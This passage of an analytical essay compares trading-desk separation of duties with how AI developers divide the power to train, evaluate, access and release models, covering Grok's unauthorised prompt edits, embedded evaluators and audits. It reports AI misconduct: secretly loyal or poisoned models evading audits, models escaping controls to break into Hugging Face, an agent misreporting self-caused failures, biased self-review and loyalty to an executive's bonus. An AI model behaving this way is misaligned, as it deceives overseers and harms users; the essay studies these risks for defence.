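Separation requires more people, and small organisations struggle most. The Washington State Auditor's Office's handbook for local governments describes offices where the same employee takes a customer's cash, writes the deposit slip, goes to the bank and balances the monthly statement. About 40% of small US companies whose managers assess their own controls reported that those controls were ineffective each year from 2013 to 2019, and Audit Analytics (2020) listed difficulty in separating duties among the reasons.

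Small organisations typically lose about as much per fraud as very large ones. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $126,000 for victims with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 for those with at least 10,000. But only 8% of the small organisations used job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 32% of larger ones.

Large firms can afford the staff, but the expense is substantial. Société Générale's new surveillance function alone was to employ several dozen people in Paris, London, New York, Tokyo and Hong Kong. Staff can also be hard to hire. KPMG's *Trends in Material Weaknesses* (2025) cites a shortage of accountants as one cause of a 14% rise in weaknesses related to accounting staff. Of the 740 companies that reported a material weakness between 2021 and 2025, 36% did so in more than one year, which suggests that many could not fix their problems quickly.

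Requiring a second person's approval can also delay payments and corrections. The delay matters more for a margin call due within the hour than for a monthly review.

Whether separation is worth the expense depends on how much a trader could lose. Suppose a small trading company would need three more employees to divide its duties properly, at a total cost of $450,000 a year. If a trader could hide a loss of $50 million, and separation reduced the annual chance of this from 2% to 1%, the expected saving would be $500,000 a year, slightly more than the cost. If the company's broker enforced a limit that kept the possible loss to $5 million, the expected saving would be only $50,000 a year, and a cheaper compensating control would make more sense. If the larger loss would bankrupt the company, it should be willing to pay more than the expected saving.

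The weak point in the calculation is the fall from 2% to 1%, which is invented. A firm could estimate its own figure better by testing its staff. US nuclear plants hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and Bunn recommended using the results to decide how many guards a plant needs. He acknowledged that the exercises are somewhat unrealistic because the guards know when they are happening. A bank could avoid this problem by entering a few fictitious trades each month without warning the checkers. Someone would play the trader and offer a plausible excuse, and the bank would count how often the checkers insisted on outside evidence. A small team outside trading and operations would have to keep a list of the test trades and remove them before they reached the accounts.

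## How do AI developers divide the power to train, test and release a model?

Bank supervisors specify which duties a bank must separate. AI developers mostly decide for themselves who may train, test or release a model, although some laws now require them to publish their procedures.

The best-known American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). At each of them a model goes through roughly the same steps. Staff choose the training data, and training, which can take months, turns it into model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Evaluators test what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended. The company has to store the weights securely, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Employees usually start using the model before the public does. After release, staff can still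 change its behaviour within minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all its answers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe the companies' procedures. The companies wrote these documents to deal with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The table also draws on the companies' other statements.

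| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Nobody named | Nobody named; plans to scan for data that conflict with its published principles for Claude | Nobody named; may check data for tampering |
| Training | Researchers, under central monitoring | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve development plans | Nobody named; security requirements apply |
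| Evaluation | Internal teams, sometimes with outside testers | Internal experts, sometimes with outside testers | Internal teams, with outside experts as needed |
| Access to weights | "Multi-party approval" | Two-party authorisation, as announced in May 2025 | Controls against access by one person, recommended only for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| Use by staff | Safety review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function", for high-risk uses |
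| Release | Safety review, overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same unnamed function |
| System prompt | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### Who approves a model

Anthropic identifies its decision-makers most clearly. Its experts draft a "Risk Report" on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They don't have to inform the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, until after they decide.

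There is one important exception. If Anthropic concludes that its model poses a serious risk, and a major reason for proceeding is that rival models already pose much the same risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The extra approval is sensible because a company can nearly always find a careless competitor to justify its decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for one person. The officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives reports that someone has broken it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so a leader of its research was also approving the risk assessments. Staff can bypass the officer and complain, anonymously if they wish, to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer,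 staff must also be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for two people to misrepresent a risk without anyone noticing.

Outsiders may learn of a decision late because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it determines that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

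OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the safeguards for each stage. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of the document in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞.

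The first of these moves may be the more important. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without internet access. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of employees' past programming work to see how the model would behave. OpenAI described the alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as mandatory before its recent model Astra could be used more widely inside the company.

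The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI employees that advises the company's leadership, may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* left the final decision to leadership, but the board could reverse it. That arrangement may change. In August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

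Google requires its "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before it releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. It does not say whether this function is a committee, an executive or a department. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate disputes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the section thin and notes that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism is fair, since a reader cannot tell whether the function is independent of the team that wants to release the model.

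Google also requires less before its own staff use a model than before it releases the model to the public. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, Google must judge its safeguards against misuse adequate before public release, but not before employees use it. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against misuse by insiders. It does require approval before "high-risk" internal use of models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research.

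### Who can stop a training run

Approval before training is less developed than approval before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this ideal an aspiration and is still writing the framework.

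OpenAI has gone further in separating the power to run a model from the power to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the research infrastructure and can halt that output within 35 seconds. The system halts output in the shared infrastructure, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

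The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, a research model gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after that person began checking. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless the person on duty also had the authority and confidence to use it.

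OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. A pause that long is costly, so it is good evidence that someone at the company can stop research for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that a safety team could do so against the chief executive's wishes.

### Two people for access to the weights

OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its controls on unreleased weights, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logs. This is the closest its framework comes to requiring two people to agree, but OpenAI does not disclose how many people must approve or exactly what they approve.

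A company could accurately say it requires multi-party approval whether its rule covers only the granting of access to a model's weights or each copy made of them, but the difference is large. Suppose two managers approve an engineer's access in January, and the engineer copies the weights to another computer in June. If the rule covers only the granting of access, nobody else has to agree to the copy. If it covers each copy, a second person has to approve this one too.

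In May 2025, Anthropic announced new protections, known as ASL-3, that included two-party authorisation for access to weights. The company promises in its current policy to maintain or improve those protections. Notes compiled by AI for Less Suffering also quote Anthropic on "multi-party authorization and mandatory code review", though that passage may describe a plan. In code review, a second engineer reads and approves a change before it takes effect, so the two measures together would cover changes to the software as well as access to the weights.

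Google is the most tentative. It ranks its security measures in levels and says only that level 3 may include measures "designed to prevent unilateral access". It recommends that level for models that have already made AI progress substantially faster. For models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends a lower level, which may include a team that watches for insider threats and checks on staff with sensitive access. Google may well have stricter controls in practice, since it says its security often exceeds these recommendations.

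None of this necessarily protects the system prompt. Someone who edits it doesn't need to copy or change the weights at all.

### How Grok's instructions changed

Grok replies publicly when users mention it under any post on X, the social network that Musk also controls. One change to its system prompt can therefore alter thousands of answers within hours.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who ran its engineering, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the change whatever the employee's attitude.

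The more serious episode came three months later, on May 14, 2025. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that Musk had helped to publicise, in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but said that it had been "circumvented".

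The company did not name the person, explain how they had evaded the review, or say whether they still worked there. The missing explanation matters most because the fix depends on the method. The employee might have used an emergency procedure, borrowed a colleague's approval, or had enough access to skip the review.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

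Only the second of these measures would stop an unauthorised change before it reached the public, and xAI gave no details of it. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a bad instruction if the published text is the one Grok is using. Someone who secretly changed the live prompt could leave the published copy as it was.

xAI did start publishing prompts, and they soon proved useful. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days earlier xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Outsiders could see the line and see xAI delete it. On July 12 the company apologised and blamed an update to other code that fed instructions to the bot, which had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users. So the published prompt may have been only part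 of the cause.

This time xAI did not claim that anyone had evaded a review. The new checks may have worked as intended, with the company approving a harmful change through the proper procedure, or they may not have covered the other code. The promised monitoring seems to have worked less well, because the faulty update stayed active for 16 hours, less than two months after xAI had promised a round-the-clock team.

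Other developers have disclosed little about how they would prevent a similar change. The reviews in their frameworks mostly respond to new capabilities or a material increase in severe risk. Google, for instance, reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement. An instruction to repeat a political claim gives a model no new capability, so it would probably not trigger such a review. These companies may have good controls on ordinary software changes that also cover system prompts, but outsiders cannot easily check.

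### Evaluators from outside

Government institutes test some models before release. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Independent research groups also test models and investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the company's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the incident.

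Since then, the debate has moved to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for them in September 2026 and committed his company to accepting them. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with some, and he included them in an outline for legislation. The outline also covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves without humans, and the pace of development. It is only a proposal and does not bind other developers. Anthropic would also benefit if its competitors had to accept the same burdens.

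OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes access much narrower than most employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

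Apollo has said that OpenAI will approve in advance a list of employees its assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Even if this rule exists to protect trade secrets, it would presumably make an employee think twice about reporting that managers ignored a test result. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees show evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked, and the employees most useful for this may not be on the list.

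OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Access to a model lets an assessor repeat a safety test, but reading messages and talking freely to staff would help the assessor learn whether managers had pressured the people who ran it.

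Under Anthropic's published rules, an organisation that reviews its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

But Anthropic promises such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that can largely automate AI research and has a public version that omits information important for judging the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments may come after the company has acted. Each year a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were right.

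An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such state law. Until the audits begin, developers largely choose how much outsiders can see. An annual audit could check whether a company follows its own rules on access to weights, but it would come too late to prevent a change like the one to Grok in May 2025.

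### What the developers keep private

The most important missing information is what happens when managers disagree with an evaluation team's objection to a release. Anthropic gives the decision to two named officers but does not explain what happens if they disagree. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its advisers under the 2025 framework, but the company does not publish how often leadership has done so. Google does not identify the people who decide, so outsiders cannot tell who could overrule them.

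The frameworks also leave out who sets the evaluators' pay and promotions. A test team may have different managers from the training team but depend on the same executive for its budget, and that executive may want the model released by a certain date. The public cannot tell how many releases have been delayed by a review, or how often staff have bypassed a required approval in an emergency.

Companies have good reason to withhold some details, such as which employees can approve access to the weights, because a spy could use that information to choose whom to bribe or threaten. That reason does not apply to the number of approvals required, the number of exceptions, or how often managers overruled the evaluators.

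OpenAI lets any employee propose that the company disclose a safety incident. If colleagues disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Anthropic's policy limits the use of contracts that would stop current or former staff from criticising its safety practices, so an evaluator could say publicly that managers had overruled them, as long as they didn't reveal other secrets.

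Anthropic has also recommended that, once AI can do most AI research, the whole industry adopt controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. But it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if others don't, because it believes a careful company acting alone could fall behind less careful ones.

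## Which lessons from trading carry over to AI developers, and which do not?

Trading firms and AI developers share a problem: an employee with legitimate access can make a change for private benefit and then hide it. But changing a model differs from making a trade, so the case for copying banks' controls rests on analogy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends some of these controls to protect models from secret changes, though it argues from computer security rather than from trading. The comparison in the table is therefore an inference, and the last column shows which of the AI controls the paper proposes.

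| In a trading firm | At an AI developer | Control that would separate the duties | Who proposes the control for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: a trader commits the firm | Starting or altering a training run | Someone outside the training team approves it | Inference from trading |
| Booking: the trade enters the firm's records | Recording the training data and every change to them | Several people approve a change, and nobody can edit the log afterwards | Banerjee and Aarne |
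| Reconciliation: staff compare the books with an outside record | Checking that the model in use is the approved one | Software compares the two models' digital fingerprints | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Settlement: money or securities change hands | Releasing the model | Several people approve the release | Banerjee and Aarne |
| Valuation: staff estimate what a position is worth | Evaluation: staff test how the model behaves | Evaluators choose the tests and do not report to the trainers | Testing at every stage: Banerjee and Aarne; independence from the trainers: inference |

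Valuing a trading position and evaluating an AI model are the closest match. In both, the person who knows most about the product also gains most from a good result, and there is no published price to resolve disagreements. Releasing a model is less like settling a trade, because settlement ends a firm's obligations under the trade, while most of a model's effects begin after its release.

### An engineer adds 20,000 conversations

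Suppose a developer is training an assistant to give companies business advice. The last stage of training uses 200,000 sample conversations, and one engineer has just added 20,000 of them. Most of the additions are useful, but in 2,000 of them the assistant advises on a takeover and quietly favours a particular investor.

If the engineer's own team trains the model, keeps the log, runs the tests and releases the result, the change will probably go through. The engineer logs it as "more business advice", which is true, and the model passes the tests, which measure accuracy and politeness. The log, the test report and the release notice all match, just as the position record and the profit report matched after the fictitious sale of futures. A colleague might notice the pattern by luck, but would probably ask the engineer about it, because the engineer is the team's expert on those data.

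Now suppose four groups do the work: record keepers, trainers, evaluators and release staff. Each can help catch the change only if it sees the right evidence.

The record keepers need to read the conversations themselves, not just the engineer's description of them. If they read 20 at random from all 200,000, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one altered conversation. If they pick the 20 from the new additions, the chance is 88%. One may not be enough, because advice that helps an investor looks innocent on its own. If they read 100 additions, they would expect to find about ten altered conversations and might notice that the same investor keeps benefiting.

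The trainers need the fingerprint of the approved data, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. If the engineer slips in the 2,000 conversations after the record keepers have finished, the data's fingerprint will no longer match the approved one, and the trainers should not start the run.

The evaluators have the hardest job. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour one politician in a narrow set of circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. None of the five standard techniques they tried for questioning a model about hidden aims exposed the loyalty when the tester did not know the politician's name, even if the tester knew the circumstances that triggered it. When the tester knew the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

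Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI model random samples of 100 conversations, from sets in which between 3% and 12.5% were altered, and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% were altered, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were altered. When 3% were altered, one of three was. These numbers are tiny, and a more skilful attacker might write data that look harmless to the checker. But the result suggests that evaluators who only question the finished model are at a disadvantage.

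A log entry about takeover advice would not help the evaluators much either, since knowing the circumstances alone did not help the testers. The evaluators need the added conversations, where the investor's name appears. They could then ask the old and new versions of the model for advice on the same takeover, changing only the investor. Lamerton and Roger found some support for this kind of test when they gave testers both the name and the circumstances. For one model, the techniques exposed loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts with the right politician and in 4% to 8% with four other politicians.

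The release staff are unlikely to discover the loyalty themselves, so they need the evaluators' report, not the trainers' summary, and the fingerprint of the model that the evaluators tested. Otherwise the engineer could submit a clean model for testing and release a different one. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about this substitution. The release staff should also check the system prompt, since an employee at xAI changed Grok's answers by editing the prompt, without touching the model's weights.

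The engineer can still succeed against all four groups if each of them relies on the phrase "more business advice".

### Familiar failures

Société Générale's trading desk grew faster than the people checking it could keep up with, and AI evaluators could fall behind even faster. Suppose trainers make 100 changes a week and evaluators can examine 50 properly. If AI agents triple the trainers' output and the evaluators get no extra help, the share they can examine properly falls from half to a sixth.

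The text that developers use in the earlier stages of training is too large for people to check. Researchers have found that 250 malicious documents can plant a hidden behaviour in fairly small models. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that the same number would work on a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Even if a filter removed 99.9% of malicious documents, an attacker would need to supply only 250,000, or about 0.0003% of the text. Someone who read 100,000 documents at random would probably not see any of them. A bank can reconcile every trade, but a developer has to protect this text by controlling where it comes from and who can change it.

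Employees who change teams cause a slightly worse problem for AI developers than for banks. An engineer who moves from training to evaluation could end up approving their own data. German banks require a transition period for the equivalent move, but waiting would not help here, because training data do not settle as a trader's positions do, and a developer may reuse the same conversations in several later models. It would be safer to bar the engineer permanently from evaluating any model that contains their changes, which requires a log of who made each change. Someone who moves from evaluation to training takes their knowledge of the tests with them, as Jérôme Kerviel took his knowledge of the month-end checks. The developer can remove their access to the test questions on the day of the move, but it also has to write some new questions.

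Shared accounts are also harder to avoid when AI agents do much of the work. Suppose an engineer's agent submits a change to the training data, and another agent directed by the same engineer approves it. The software accepts the change because the two agents use different accounts. The formal rule that a task should need at least k people refers to human beings, so a developer should count each agent as the person who directs it. If a whole team directs an agent through one account, nobody can tell from the log whose instruction it followed.

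Test results that depend on the trainers' explanations are already a problem. In 2026, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), this left the public with only the company's word. OpenAI may well have been right, but the institute was like a clerk who finds a break, hears that the trader has corrected it, and cannot see the new entry.

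Evaluators can't automatically reject the trainers' explanations, because bad test results often have innocent causes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run on other models. Astra set the models' token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A trainer who blamed the poor results on the set-up would have been correct. An evaluator could check that explanation by repeating the test with a larger budget, much as a back office phones the counterparty to confirm a trade. Evaluators therefore need their own access to the model and enough computing power to repeat a test without asking the trainers for it.

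### AI agents that check their own work

Overstretched evaluators will want AI agents to do some of the checking. Coding agents already write software changes and review them. This resembles the maker-checker rule, except that the maker and the checker may be the same model.

AI agents' work needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. A model that makes a mistake while doing a task may well make it again while checking the result.

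Models can also be too lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models rate the same work in different settings. In one test, models wrote repairs for faulty software and rated whether each repair was correct. When a model saw the repairs in a new conversation, it rated a working repair above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated each repair in the same response in which it had written it, mainly because it became too generous to the broken ones. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

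The models in this experiment are mostly from 2025, so the exact figures may be out of date. Even so, developers should at least run the check in a new conversation, since this takes little effort.

Hiding the author's name is a less promising remedy. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something had little effect by itself. In an experiment described in Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned labels, and neither gave meaningfully higher marks to code with its own company's label. The bias seems to come from the work or the conversation, not from the label. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers without knowing who had written them, yet every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Removing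 the marking guide did not weaken it, so rewriting the guide is unlikely to remove the bias.

A different model from the same company may not be independent enough either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images. When judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models assessed other Qwen-based models, they favoured the other model's work in nine of 12 pairings. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites other studies in which such favouritism remained after researchers allowed for the quality of the answers. This favouritism is a shared cause that, in the earlier arithmetic, defeats two checks at once. A developer that wants an independent AI checker should probably use another company's model and have people examine a sample of what it approves.

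An AI checker also needs the power to block a change until a named person resolves its objection, because spotting a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents whose reviews of their own work raised many of the problems that experts later found. The agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. The 74 alerts raised by Kerviel's colleagues had little more effect.

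### No clearing house for a model

If the trader's firm deleted every record of the 100 futures, the clearing house would still demand its €100,000. But nobody outside an AI developer has a matching record of its training data, and altering a model does not trigger a daily demand for cash. So all four groups in the example could do their jobs honestly and still be comparing one internal record with another.

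Some banks make traders take two weeks' leave because a rogue trader has to keep the deception going, and it may come to light while the trader is away. This safeguard does not carry over to AI developers, because a rogue engineer's work is finished when training ends and mandatory leave would reveal nothing.

Developers can create some substitutes for outside evidence. They could deposit fingerprints of their data and models with an outside body each day, so that nobody could rewrite the record later. But this would not reveal a record that was false when it was deposited. At present, the same data and settings do not reliably produce the same model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that outsiders could repeat exactly, which would be closer to real reconciliation. They also recommend something developers could start doing now, which is to plant known malicious samples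 and see whether the data filters catch them, much as a bank might enter fictitious trades to test its back office.

AI developers should also rely more than banks do on approval before an act. In trading, confirmation, reconciliation and price verification happen after the trade, sometimes weeks later. They are still useful because the firm can then close the position and stop the loss from growing. A developer that finds out on Friday that somebody copied its model weights on Monday cannot recall them, and whoever has the copy can make more. A check that catches nearly every improper act within a week would be excellent for futures trading, but for stolen weights it would do little except identify the thief. A secret loyalty in a model that runs only on the company's own computers is an intermediate case. The company can withdraw the model when it finds the loyalty, but it can't undo the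 effects of advice that customers have already followed.

### When the insider runs the company

Executives at most banks in this history wanted to find the hidden loss, but an executive at an AI developer could be the person who wants a hidden loyalty in the model. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Splitting the work among four groups therefore gives little protection if all four report to the person they need to stop.

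In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. In the past, a coup needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. The report describes how AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later uses in its army. A few officials could also keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

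The report proposes that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

Most of these proposals put some of the checking outside the company, where it belongs if the chief executive is the suspect. But the first danger in the report weakens separation of duties in any organisation. If AI agents do the clerks' jobs and obey the person at the top, that person never has to ask a colleague for help and risk being reported.

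Some evidence suggests that a reporting line can influence an AI model even if nobody gives it an improper order. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested models that reported to a chief executive and were asked for advice on investment spending. The models were significantly more likely to recommend cuts when the executive's bonus depended on raising current earnings. They often worked out how a cut would help to reach the bonus target, and did not treat this as a conflict of interest. Changing the models' instructions reduced the effect, but disclosing the conflict alone did not eliminate it. Steering advice towards a bonus is much less serious than helping with a coup, but a developer should not assume that an AI checker is impartial because it has no salary or career to protect.

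Buying from several providers protects a buyer only if the buyer uses them as checks on each other. Suppose a government buys models from three developers, and each has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 14%, compared with 5% for a single model. The chance that two or more are disloyal is only 0.7%. So the government is much safer if two models must agree before anything important happens, but less safe than with a single model if any one of them can act alone. However, the models may fail together, since developers train them on much of the same public text.

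Sharing powerful systems with more groups also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Developers can reduce this risk by letting outsiders use a model without giving them its weights.

### Would separation slow down safety research?

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would reduce productivity. For example, they suggest dividing the work on data filters among several teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They admit that this could produce worse filters and would give more power to the few people who still see everything. Société Générale had a similar problem when it split its controls among so many units that nobody had an overview.

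Safety researchers have a particular reason to object to needing a second person's approval. They study dangerous behaviour by retraining models, examining their weights and trying out attacks. If each attempt needs approval, the rule will delay work meant to make models safer.

Most experiments never reach the public, so they do not need a full review. Suppose researchers run 500 experiments a month, but only ten changes enter the model the company plans to release. If a full review takes three hours, reviewing everything would take 1,500 hours a month, while reviewing the ten changes would take 30. The other experiments still need fixed limits, especially on copying model weights and connecting to the internet, because a powerful model can do damage before its release. Within those limits, researchers could work without asking permission each time.

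An AI developer can also make it easier to stop a model than to change one. If a model starts giving dangerous answers at night, one person should be able to switch it off or restore the last approved version, but releasing a new version should require a second person's approval. A dishonest engineer gains little from being able to restore an old model, unless it already has a hidden loyalty trained into it.

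Some delay will remain, but a model can take months to train, so a two-day review before release adds little to the schedule if the developer employs enough evaluators to finish in two days.
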